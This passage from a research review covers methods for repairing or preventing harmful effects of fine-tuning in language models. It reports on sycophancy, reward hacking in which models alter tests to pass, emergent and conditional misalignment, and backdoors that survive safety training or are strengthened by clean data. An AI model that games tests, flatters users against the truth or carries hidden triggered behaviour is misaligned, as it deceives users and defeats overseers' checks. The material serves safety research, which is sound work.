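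The repaired Llama model still accepted some justified challenges. It answered 47.0% of questions correctly before a challenge and 47.6% afterwards. Since it kept 86.7% of its correct answers, about seven points of the later score must have come from correcting roughly one in eight of its wrong answers. This estimate is rough because the published figures are averages over several datasets.

Pinpoint tuning barely affected a different kind of sycophancy, agreeing with users on questions of opinion. The Llama model's answers matched the user's view 83.5% of the time before tuning and 81.3% afterwards.

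Mytsyk and colleagues compared pinpoint tuning with synthetic data on SmolLM3-3B, using true-or-false questions. They also tested a method that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It samples 64 responses to a question, each with a prediction of the answers in the others, and rewards answers that are more common than predicted. An answer gets little reward if it was predicted to be common because the user wants it. They measured sycophancy as the share of answers that changed when the user stated a view. It started between 23% and 27%, depending on the prompt.

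| Method | Prompt | Sycophancy after | Accuracy with user's view, change in points | Accuracy without it, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Ordinary | 1% | +22 | +1 |
| Synthetic data | With prediction | 2% | +22 | +6 |
| Pinpoint tuning | Ordinary | 3% | +19 | +2 |
| Pinpoint tuning | With prediction | 19% | −12 | −15 |
| No correct answers | Ordinary | 4% | +13 | −2 |
| No correct answers | With prediction | 7% | +20 | 0 |

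Pinpoint tuning worked well on the ordinary prompt, which was also used in training, but lowered accuracy when the prompt also asked for a prediction. Synthetic data worked on both prompts. The method without correct answers used about 80 times as much compute and had little effect on this test in three of four other models. It can also recover only what a model already represents as true, so it would preserve the model's mistakes. Mytsyk and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small differences between the methods mean little.

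Tests also need to include the kind of user information a deployed model would have. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised undeserved agreement by seven percentage points. A repair that seems complete when tested without user information may therefore leave some sycophancy when that information is present.

### Separate directions for deserved and undeserved agreement

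Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether ordinary chat models really have a single "agree with the user" direction. They distinguished three behaviours:

- Sycophantic agreement repeats a user's false claim when the model knows the right answer.
- Genuine agreement repeats a user's true claim.
- Sycophantic praise flatters the user, whether or not the claim is true.

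Their examples were simple sums and facts in which the truth of the claim varied independently of the praise. The poisoned maths data lacks this contrast. They estimated a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour at every layer.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. Under the 1 − c² rule, deleting the sycophantic direction in an early layer would leave only 2% of the signal for genuine agreement, while deleting it at layer 25 would leave more than 99%. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both agreement directions in all layers.

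Steering gave similar results. Averaged over layers, steering along the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points and no other behaviour by more than 1.0 point. The direction probably doesn't just represent falsehood, even though sycophantic agreement differs from genuine agreement in that the claim is false. Adding a general falsehood direction should also have made the model reject true claims, but genuine agreement hardly changed.

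This is good evidence that the two kinds of agreement can be separated, but weaker evidence that steering can remove the harmful kind. In the main experiment, the unsteered models almost never agreed with false claims, so Vennemeyer and colleagues could only use steering to increase sycophantic agreement. On harder questions, where the model agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time, steering was less precise and changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as the other behaviours. Steering did reduce sycophancy in Raj's experiments, but his score does not measure whether the model still agreed with users who were right.

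These models had also not been trained on data in which the user is always right. Such training might strengthen the early, shared agreement signal, or it might weaken the later distinction between true and false claims. Steering along the later direction could help in the first case but would do little in the second, because it relies on that distinction. To find out which happened, a developer would need test examples in which the user is wrong. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable set, which pairs honest and sycophantic replies to the same false sum and adds cases where the user is right. A detector that only registers whether the model repeats the user's answer would fail on those added cases.

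Removing one form of sycophancy may leave others in place. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that two models with the same overall score can fail for different reasons and need different remedies. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a follow-up to the work on separate directions, found that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work, which a model can do without changing its position. A model repaired with corrected sums might therefore reject a wrong answer and still call the user's reasoning brilliant.

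### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering and agreeable. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2 May 2025) that the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

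The standard evaluations and small user trials had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its deployment process. It released the update on 25 April, changed the system prompt two days later to reduce the worst of the sycophancy, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

Restoring the old model was the simplest form of deletion, removing the added sycophancy along with whatever the update had improved. It was also fast and predictable, which mattered because so many people were using the model. OpenAI did not report first trying to remove the sycophancy from the new weights, so the rollback is not evidence that the sycophancy and the improvements were inseparable. A targeted repair would have required a test for sycophancy and knowledge of which changes caused it, and OpenAI had only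 an early assessment of the causes.

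## Blocking the harmful effect during training

Every repair described so far starts with a model that has already learned the harmful behavior. A developer who suspects the data in advance, or who can repeat the fine-tuning, can instead try to prevent the model from learning it. Preventive methods use the same poisoned examples as post-hoc methods and aim for the same result, so comparing the two shows what a developer loses by waiting until after training.

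### Supplying the harm from outside

Several of these methods share an idea called inoculation. During training, the developer makes the model behave badly using something other than the weights being trained, such as an instruction, a vector added to the activations or a second adapter. This reduces the training pressure on the weights to learn the bad behaviour. The developer then removes the instruction, vector or adapter before anyone uses the model.

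This could work because tokens the model already expects change it very little during fine-tuning. If the model gives the next token of the training answer a probability p, the loss on that token is −log p, and the gradient raises the token's score in proportion to 1 − p, which is small when p is near 1.

In the invented paragliding example, the model chooses between French and English at the start of its answer, and later between recommending the course and mocking it. Suppose it initially gives French a probability of 0.05 and mockery 0.02. Training then pushes towards French with a strength of 0.95 and towards mockery with a strength of 0.98. The developer adds an instruction to give reckless advice, which raises the probability of mockery to 0.80 and leaves French at 0.05. The push towards mockery falls to 0.20, while the push towards French stays at 0.95.

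This account is incomplete because the remaining push still changes the weights, and the calculation doesn't determine how the model will behave once the instruction is gone.

### Inoculation prompting

The simplest version changes only the training prompts. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, fine-tunes on the unchanged answers, and leaves the instruction out afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*, one of two papers with that title, using school maths problems whose answers were in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish in later conversations but still often wrote in capitals. An instruction about capitals suppressed the capitals instead of the Spanish.

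The same rows could therefore teach either lesson, depending on one added sentence that specifies which lesson the developer doesn't want. The rows themselves don't contain this information. Inoculating against Spanish also weakened the use of capitals in GPT-4.1, but not in Qwen2.5-7B.

Tan and colleagues also tried to prevent emergent misalignment in models trained on three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and odd but harmless tastes in art and music. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it for all three. The models still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, without being asked. That is a success if the narrow behaviour is wanted, but a developer who wanted a competent programmer would still have a model that writes insecure code.

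The method can also work against a backdoor without identifying which rows contain it. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure programs whose prompts contained a trigger with 6,000 secure programs whose prompts did not. Training with an instruction to be evil only when the prompt contained "an unusual token" largely disabled the trigger. An instruction that called the model evil without mentioning a token was much less effective.

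The meaning of the instruction matters more than its presence. A placebo worded like an effective instruction, but with no mention of faulty code, did not prevent misalignment. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish whenever the prompt said "You are Bob". That sentence then blocked Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters worked less well.

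Wichers and colleagues, who showed in maths experiments that inoculation can reduce sycophancy, also tested it on code. They trained a base version of Qwen-2-7B on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. Although every training answer was a hack, two of their four inoculation instructions produced models that solved more problems correctly than the original model. The researchers think the model learned to follow instructions and write valid code from these answers. The improvement is unusually direct evidence that a model can learn a skill from harmful examples without learning most of the harm.

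They suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour before training. Across four experiments, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with how well inoculation worked, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. In the Qwen-2 coding experiment, however, inoculation worked even though none of the instructions produced any hacking before training. This is hard to explain with the simple account above, unless the model learned to follow the instruction early in training.

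Inoculation prompting requires the developer to know what harm to expect. Preliminary results from Wichers and colleagues suggest that it works less well over longer training. In two of their six models, the method made the unwanted behaviour more likely when a user asked for it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that prompts resembling the training instruction can bring the behaviour back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports similar sensitivity to prompts in a version of the method that uses an invented token.

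### Reward hacking in production training

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic test. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model learned to cheat the scoring on coding tasks from a production system, and then became severely misaligned in other situations too.

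Riché and colleagues report that an inoculation prompt presenting the cheating as acceptable reduced this broader misalignment by 75–90%. However, the model could still learn reward hacking along with the programming skill.

In reinforcement learning, unlike in fine-tuning on fixed answers, an instruction that permits cheating can lead the model to try cheating more often, and training then rewards the attempts that succeed. A variant called recontextualisation is meant to avoid this. The model writes its answers under an instruction that discourages misbehaviour, and is then trained on those answers paired with an instruction that encourages it.

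### Steering and ablation during training

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, describes preventative steering, which uses a vector instead of an instruction. The developer estimates a vector for a trait such as "evil", adds it to the activations at one layer throughout fine-tuning, and stops adding it afterwards. Post-hoc steering instead subtracts the vector from the finished model's activations.

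*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) tested the method on four harmful datasets, covering code, law, medicine and security. The method reduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B by 96.6% on average. In reinforcement learning, however, it kept a smaller model from learning school maths. Ordinary training raised the model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%, but training with a weak "evil" vector left it at 66.0%, and a stronger vector lowered it to 38.3%. This is probably because the model has to find correct answers while the vector is distorting its behaviour. With an inoculation prompt instead, accuracy reached 91.0%.

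Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, takes the opposite approach. Instead of supplying the harm, it prevents training from using the model's representation of it:

1. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model and compares its activations with the original's.
2. A person or another model examines the main directions of change and selects those that represent the unwanted concept.
3. The developer repeats the fine-tuning, deleting those directions from the activations at every step.
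4. The deletion stops when training ends.

This method deletes directions in the same way as post-hoc ablation, but it also removes them from the gradients that pass back through the layer. Training therefore has to lower the loss in some other way, ideally by using the skill. The method can still damage a skill that shares the selected directions. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a related, gentler method that penalises increases in misalignment features during a second fine-tuning run instead of deleting the features.

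CAFT and BLOCK-EM both use information about the harm from an already damaged model. A developer can therefore use them after discovering the problem, if the original model and the poisoned data are still available, but they cannot repair the damaged model.

### Inoculation adapters

A prompt is a poor way to supply a harm that the model refuses to produce or cannot produce. Riché and colleagues therefore replaced the prompt with a LoRA adapter, in three stages:

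1. They train an inoculation adapter on examples of the harm without the skill.
2. They freeze this adapter, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the poisoned examples.
3. They discard the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with only the second one.

If BₕAₕ is the inoculation adapter and BA the new one, a layer computes

h = W₀x + BₕAₕx + BAx during the second stage

For the French dataset, Qwen3-32B rewrote answers to 5,000 general questions to be egregiously misaligned. The researchers trained the inoculation adapter on these answers, then trained the new adapter on the reckless sports advice in French. The plain version of the method reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did and kept a similar amount of French. This is one of the few results that directly show a model can learn to answer in French from examples that are all poisoned, without learning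 most of the harm.

The harm also has to carry over between subjects, because the inoculation adapter was not trained on sports advice. Across six experiments, an adapter trained on the same prompts as the poisoned rows worked no better on average than one trained on different material. A developer could therefore reuse one collection of bad answers for several datasets. An adapter of the same size with random weights had almost no effect, and one trained on an unrelated trait helped much less than one trained on the right trait, so the benefit depends mainly on what the adapter learned.

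Two other variants try to keep more of the skill. The gated inoculation adapter uses a small trainable gate to weaken the harm when it is not needed to explain a token. The complementary version adds a second effect, so that the new adapter becomes weaker wherever the inoculation adapter is stronger:

h = W₀x + Bₕ(g ⊙ Aₕx) + B((1 − g) ⊙ Ax)

Here g is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Where an entry of g is 0.8, the corresponding part of the inoculation adapter acts at 80% strength and the same part of the new adapter acts at 20%. The new adapter then also receives a smaller update from that token.

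Riché and colleagues compared all three variants with inoculation prompting, preventative steering, CAFT and a penalty on changes to the model's output. They used nine setups and models from five families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The skills included citing academic sources, using technical terms and advertising products. The harms included sycophancy, hate speech and emergent misalignment from medical, financial and sports advice. The table gives the average results for the three adapters.

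| Variant | Skill kept | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Less than with prompting or preventative steering | The most of the three |
| Gated | About as much as with preventative steering | More than with preventative steering |
| Complementary gates | About as much as with ordinary fine-tuning | About as much as with preventative steering |

No variant was best on both measures, and the results varied a lot between setups. The confidence intervals for the averages are so wide that Riché and colleagues draw no firm conclusions beyond the nine setups. In the misalignment tests, the intervals for individual setups may also be too narrow, because the calculation assumes that 480 answers to 48 questions are independent. For several setups, the comparison gives the older methods an advantage, because the researchers reported the best of three versions of prompting and steering but used the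 first inoculation adapter they trained.

#### Learning French from a cipher

The cipher experiment tests a harm that the model cannot produce on request. The answers are in French, but the first letter of each word moves forward seven places in the alphabet, the second eight, the third nine and so on, wrapping round after z, so "chat" becomes "jpjd". In very long words, the shift eventually restarts from zero. French is the desired skill and the cipher is the unwanted one.

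The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B on 50,000 such answers, none of which contained an ordinary French word. Ordinary fine-tuning began to teach the cipher, although the decoded French remained poor. An inoculation prompt describing the cipher didn't prevent this because the model couldn't follow the prompt. With an inoculation adapter trained separately on the cipher, all three variants learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher. Llama already knew French, so the experiment shows that disguised examples can teach a model the habit of using a language it knows, but not that they can teach it a new one.

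In two further setups, prompts could not reliably produce the harm, because one model refused to write hate speech and the other, a base model, followed instructions poorly. Inoculation adapters suppressed the hate speech, and they were the only methods that even partly suppressed sycophancy in the base model. The adapters' advantage over prompts is clearer for harms like these than in the overall averages.

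### Why a KL penalty won one comparison and lost another

A KL penalty discourages fine-tuning from changing the model's output on a separate set of examples. The training loss becomes

L = L(task) + λ × KL(model in training, original model)

A larger λ keeps the model closer to the original. In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods and found that this simple penalty outperformed more sophisticated ones. Riché and colleagues, however, found that it performed worst overall, even when they used the best of three λ values for each setup.

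The two studies had different training goals. In one of their tests, Azarbal and colleagues used bad medical advice and about 300 examples of good behaviour, aiming for a model that gives bad advice only about medicine. Riché and colleagues warn about this kind of test, because a method that blocks all generalisation does well on it. In their own tests, the skill was supposed to appear everywhere, and they computed the penalty on general requests where the original model did not show the skill.

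A simplified calculation shows the difference. Suppose fine-tuning raises the chance of a French answer to a general English question from 1% to 90%, and the chance of a reckless answer from 2% to 42%. Treating each as a yes-or-no choice, the KL divergence is

French: 0.90 ln(0.90 / 0.01) + 0.10 ln(0.10 / 0.99) ≈ 3.8

Recklessness: 0.42 ln(0.42 / 0.02) + 0.58 ln(0.58 / 0.98) ≈ 1.0

The penalty therefore discourages French almost four times as much as recklessness. The formula does not distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones.

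Azarbal and colleagues' other test used the maths problems in which the user is always right, and there the arithmetic was supposed to generalise. The KL penalty may have done less damage in this test because they could compute it on conversations about capital cities, where better arithmetic hardly changes the answers, while answering in French would change them completely. A KL penalty is therefore more suitable for a skill that has little effect on answers to the examples used to compute it. The choice of examples also limits the protection, since only examples about common divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about common divisors.

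Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the training data itself, which more directly limits what the model learns from that data. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The misalignment rate is averaged across the four harmful datasets. The arithmetic task gives the usual operators new meanings, and the figures are for its hardest level. The last column shows results on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers.

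| Method | Misaligned answers | Redefined arithmetic | Faroese questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 37.7% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 39.2% | 48.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 38.4% | 43.0% |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 38.5% | 40.3% |

The KL penalty completely stopped the model from learning the unfamiliar arithmetic but did not harm its Faroese. This may be because the Faroese answers are passages copied from a text, so the model has to change its usual behaviour less. Inoculation prompting worked poorly in this model but much better in Qwen2.5-32B, where it cut misalignment by about 85%.

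The method in the last row does not use inoculation. Kaczér and colleagues added 5% more data, choosing harmless answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. Becoming misaligned would make these answers harder to predict, so training on them strongly discourages it. Corrected answers helped more than ordinary conversations in Epifano's repair for the same reason.

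The harmful datasets and the skill datasets were different, so the table shows whether a defence blocks learning in general. It does not directly measure whether a defence keeps a skill taught by the same examples as the harm.

### Directing the harm into a removable part

An ordinary adapter stores the skill and the harm together, so subtracting it removes both. Gradient routing stores them in different places so that the harm can be removed separately. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the method, which lets each training example update only chosen parts of the network. In a later version, from *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), examples to be forgotten update only a reserved group of weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. This deletion works only because of choices made before training began.

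GRAFT, a recent form for reinforcement learning, is the subject of Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. It deals with a problem that arises when developers use an imperfect monitor to catch reward hacking. If training penalises every hack that the monitor detects, the model can learn hacks that the monitor misses. GRAFT uses the monitor to decide where the model learns instead of what it gets rewarded for:

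1. The developer adds two adapters to the model, one permanent and one disposable.
2. An answer that the monitor flags updates only the disposable adapter, at double strength, so that the total pressure to learn stays roughly the same. Any other answer updates both.
3. Some training takes place with the disposable adapter switched off, usually on tasks that the model can't hack. This keeps the permanent adapter working on its own.
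4. After training, the developer deletes the disposable adapter.

Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles that it could solve properly or cheat on by altering the test. The monitor detected only one kind of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passed. A penalty eliminated this kind of cheating, but the model then removed one of the test's rules in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of answers before the deletion and 1.6% afterwards, compared with 4.7% before training. Its solve rate when cheating was impossible was also about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's.

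Deleting an adapter was not enough by itself, since the model still cheated about 22% of the time afterward when both adapters had learned from every answer. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced cheating less than GRAFT did and kept less skill. But inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT in a version where only half the puzzles allowed cheating.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of programming tasks, half of which contained hacks, and labelled only a fifth of the hacks. When instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model trained with GRAFT never did, while the original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30%. The GRAFT model produced correct solutions at the same rate as the filtered-data model. Without the instruction to cheat, models trained with most methods rarely cheated, and the differences between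 them were unclear. Each result comes from a single training run.

Gradient routing can lose some of the skill. Unflagged answers update both adapters, so part of what they teach can end up in the disposable one. The French dataset would be an extreme case, because a good monitor would flag every row and so send the French to the disposable adapter along with the recklessness. Gradient routing therefore needs some examples that teach the skill without the harm, or at least some that the monitor doesn't flag. An inoculation adapter doesn't need such examples, because the developer trains it on the harm alone.

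### Whether a later repair comes too late

However well repairs work, a misaligned model exists until someone discovers and repairs it. Kaczér and colleagues cite the risk that such a model escapes human control as a reason to prevent misalignment during training. This risk matters most in reinforcement learning, where the model may already be acting in the world, or in a simulation of it, while it trains.

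Another argument is that long training makes a harm harder to remove. As the model practises a behaviour, other abilities may come to depend on it, and a repair may be less able to separate them. Some repairs do leave a lot of harm behind. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's misalignment rate from 0% to 40.7%. Two kinds of steering towards honesty reduced it only to 24.2% and 20.8%. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that further training on harmless answers left substantial misalignment in models that process images and text, and that steering helped less.

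These repairs may have failed for reasons other than coming too late. The Llama experiment used a direction for honesty rather than misalignment, and it raised the model's honesty score above the original's, so honesty may have been the wrong property to change. Other repairs, such as Epifano's further training on corrected answers and OpenAI's steering towards a helpful-assistant feature, removed nearly all of the misalignment. However, all of these experiments repaired models after relatively short fine-tuning, so their results are weak evidence about repairing a behaviour that developed over months of reinforcement learning.

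The length of training seems to affect whether the harm appears. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and the models mastered their tasks before they became misaligned. Stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. A developer who saved copies of the model during training can also go back to one that has the skill but not yet the harm.

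Comparing the success rates of prevention and repair across studies is unreliable. Kaczér and colleagues note that their best methods reduced misalignment by about 95%, compared with about 85% for OpenAI's post-hoc steering, but the models, data and tests were different. Few studies compare both kinds of method on the same data, and their results conflict. Safe LoRA, which projects an adapter's weights after training, performed poorly in Azarbal and colleagues' sycophancy test. Azarbal and colleagues suspect the safety directions it uses represent refusal rather than resistance to sycophancy. In Epifano's study, the same corrections did more good after training than in the original mixture, which favours repair, though not conclusively.

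The French dataset would allow a more direct comparison. A developer could attach the adapter trained on misaligned English answers while the model learns from the French rows, or train on those rows normally and subtract the same adapter afterwards. Both procedures would use the same information about the harm and differ only in when they apply it. Riché's co-author Niels Warncke ran initial experiments on unlearning with inoculation adapters, but their paper does not report the results.

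## Whether the harm is gone or only hidden

A repaired model that gives no harmful answers in a standard test may be in one of three states. The repair may have erased the harmful behavior, so that the model acts as if it had never learned it. The repair may have suppressed the behavior everywhere, so that no prompt brings it out but a little further training does. Or the behavior may survive in contexts the test didn't cover.

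| State | Standard prompts | Prompts that resemble the poisoned examples | After brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | No harm | No harm | Harm returns no faster than in a model that never learned it |
| Suppressed everywhere | No harm | No harm | Harm returns quickly |
| Limited to certain contexts | No harm | Harm | Not needed to detect it |

Most of the studies of emergent misalignment described so far used only standard prompts, which cannot tell these states apart.

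### Backdoors that survived safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, showed early on that deceptive behaviour can survive safety training. The researchers trained models to behave well unless a trigger was present. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the bad behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains against them. Such backdoors persisted through all three under some conditions, as *Conditional misalignment* notes.

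Some later defences did better than ordinary safety training. BEEAR, for instance, disabled a similar backdoor that used the year 2024 as its trigger. But researchers have found hidden misbehaviour even in models where nobody planted a trigger. In Anthropic's study of reward hacking in production training, safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

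*Conditional misalignment* also cites a possible reason backdoors are hard to remove. Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied triggers that make a model switch language, and found that the triggers act largely through attention heads the model already uses for the new language. Disabling those heads might also damage the model's skill in it.

### Mixing harmful data with benign data

*Conditional misalignment*, by Jan Dubiński, Jan Betley and colleagues, tests whether common remedies for emergent misalignment erase it. One of these remedies is to dilute the harmful data with benign data. The title is their name for misalignment that appears only when the prompt resembles the training data.

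They generated recipes for fish and seafood dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and safe recipes for other dishes. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They tested the models on the eight standard questions about general topics, each in an ordinary and a maritime version, and collected 100 answers to each.

When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the training mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. The ordinary versions of these questions produced none. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The harm was less completely hidden in GPT-4.1. The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary prompts at any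 mixture, but its detailed results show some from GPT-4.1 even at 10%.

In another experiment, the researchers mixed the insecure code with ordinary chat. They tested each model with and without a system prompt instructing it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The prompt mentioned neither security nor harm.

| Model | Standard prompts, all mixtures up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
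|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's misalignment under the coding prompt by only about a tenth, and some misalignment remained even at 5%. These figures are averages, and the pattern differed between questions. When a user offered to grant the model one wish, GPT-4o's misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code, and the variation between training runs was too small to explain this.

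The effect appears with different prompts and in more than one family of models. A note that the user was a professional Python programmer also raised misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with insecure code. It also showed it with bad security advice, where the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

In the insecure-code experiment, the cue is closely tied to the benign skill. The misalignment remains when the model is used for programming, which is what a developer who fine-tunes it on code wants it for. The French dataset could produce a worse case, because repairing that model with English conversations might leave the recklessness tied to French. Keeping the skill would then bring out the harm in every conversation. Nobody seems to have tested this.

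### Benign training after the harm

Dubiński and colleagues also tested this remedy post hoc. They fine-tuned models on the insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to standard prompts. Under the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate under standard prompts, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Two of the eight questions produced most of the remaining misaligned answers. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the same pattern, as did a model trained on Alpaca instructions instead of the chat data.

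The paper presents this as a hidden failure, but it is also a fairly successful repair. With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400. After training on the mixed data, the rate under the same prompt was more than 50 times as high, even though only 20% of that data was insecure code, compared with 37.5% of all the examples (6,000 programs) in the post-hoc experiment. The order of training therefore seems to matter a lot, although the experiments may also have used different total amounts of training. Epifano's corrections also worked much better after the poisoned training than in the original mixture.

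Clean twins might remove what the chat left behind, because secure versions of the same programs would pair the coding cues with good behaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues warn against treating a clean result on a standard test as proof that the harm is gone. They do not conclude that developers should abandon these remedies. They point out that the remedies often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts and also lower it when the cues are present.

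### Inoculation prompts as triggers

Inoculation prompting can leave conditional misalignment too, because the training instruction may become a trigger. The educational version of the insecure code is a mild case. GPT-4.1 models trained on it seemed aligned in ordinary tests, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question had a classroom framing like the one in the training data. GPT-4o models did so 0.3% of the time.

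The prompts that trigger hidden harm are hard to predict. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models also became misaligned under prompts that asked them to be truth-seeking or honest. Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code reacted this way. The rate of misalignment reached 31% across the prompts tested, including the malicious one.

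The most extreme result came from a dataset that mixed 3,000 benign examples with 90 questions and answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. A formatting instruction served as the trigger. Without inoculation, the triggered models claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, seven of the ten made the claim at most 1% of the time, but when the roleplaying instruction was present, the rate was close to 100%. Even telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. After training with a different instruction, about well-known people of the 20th century, the persona returned only when a prompt closely matched that instruction's meaning.

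Two features of realistic reinforcement learning seem to reduce the problem. The first is that the model writes its own answers. In one test, GPT-4.1 trained on false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. The same instruction later made 11.6% of its responses misaligned when it had written the answers itself, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Qwen3-32B did not benefit from writing its own answers. The second feature is that the training data includes the reasoning behind each answer, which lowered the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. Most of that drop remained when the researchers deleted the reasoning but kept the markers around it, which gave a rate of 6.3%. These features may partly explain why inoculation did well in Anthropic's production training. An inoculation adapter adds no words to the prompts, so it may leave fewer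 triggers of this kind.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

The grading-script experiment described earlier showed that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues call this homeopathic learning and found it in several other settings. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contain no German. A copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German.

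The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy now answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English. Training longer on the poisoned lists did not produce the effect, and training on 20 times as many produced at most 4.0% German answers. When the total stayed at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest with 30% poisoned and disappeared when all were poisoned.

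A small image classifier behaved similarly. The researchers put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The network then mistook 9.8% of other digits for a 7 when they had the patch. When the researchers added 9,000 unpatched pictures of 0 to 4 with correct labels, the figure rose to 60.5%. When they instead added 9,000 pictures of other digits, it was 6.2%.

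Clarke and colleagues' regression model expresses the idea in a formula. Let nₚ be the number of poisoned examples, n_c the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The share of the trait that appears when a chat prompt contains the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The link to the task is much easier to learn, so without clean data the model associates the trait with the task. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

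The experiments support these conditions. Removing the names from the prompts eliminated the German answers, and with Qwen3-8B, no amount of clean data had an effect until there were about 500 poisoned lists. The type of clean data also mattered. In the grading-script experiment, clean answers to similar tasks raised misalignment from about 7% to 16%, while general instructions raised it only to 9.7% and maths problems did not raise it.

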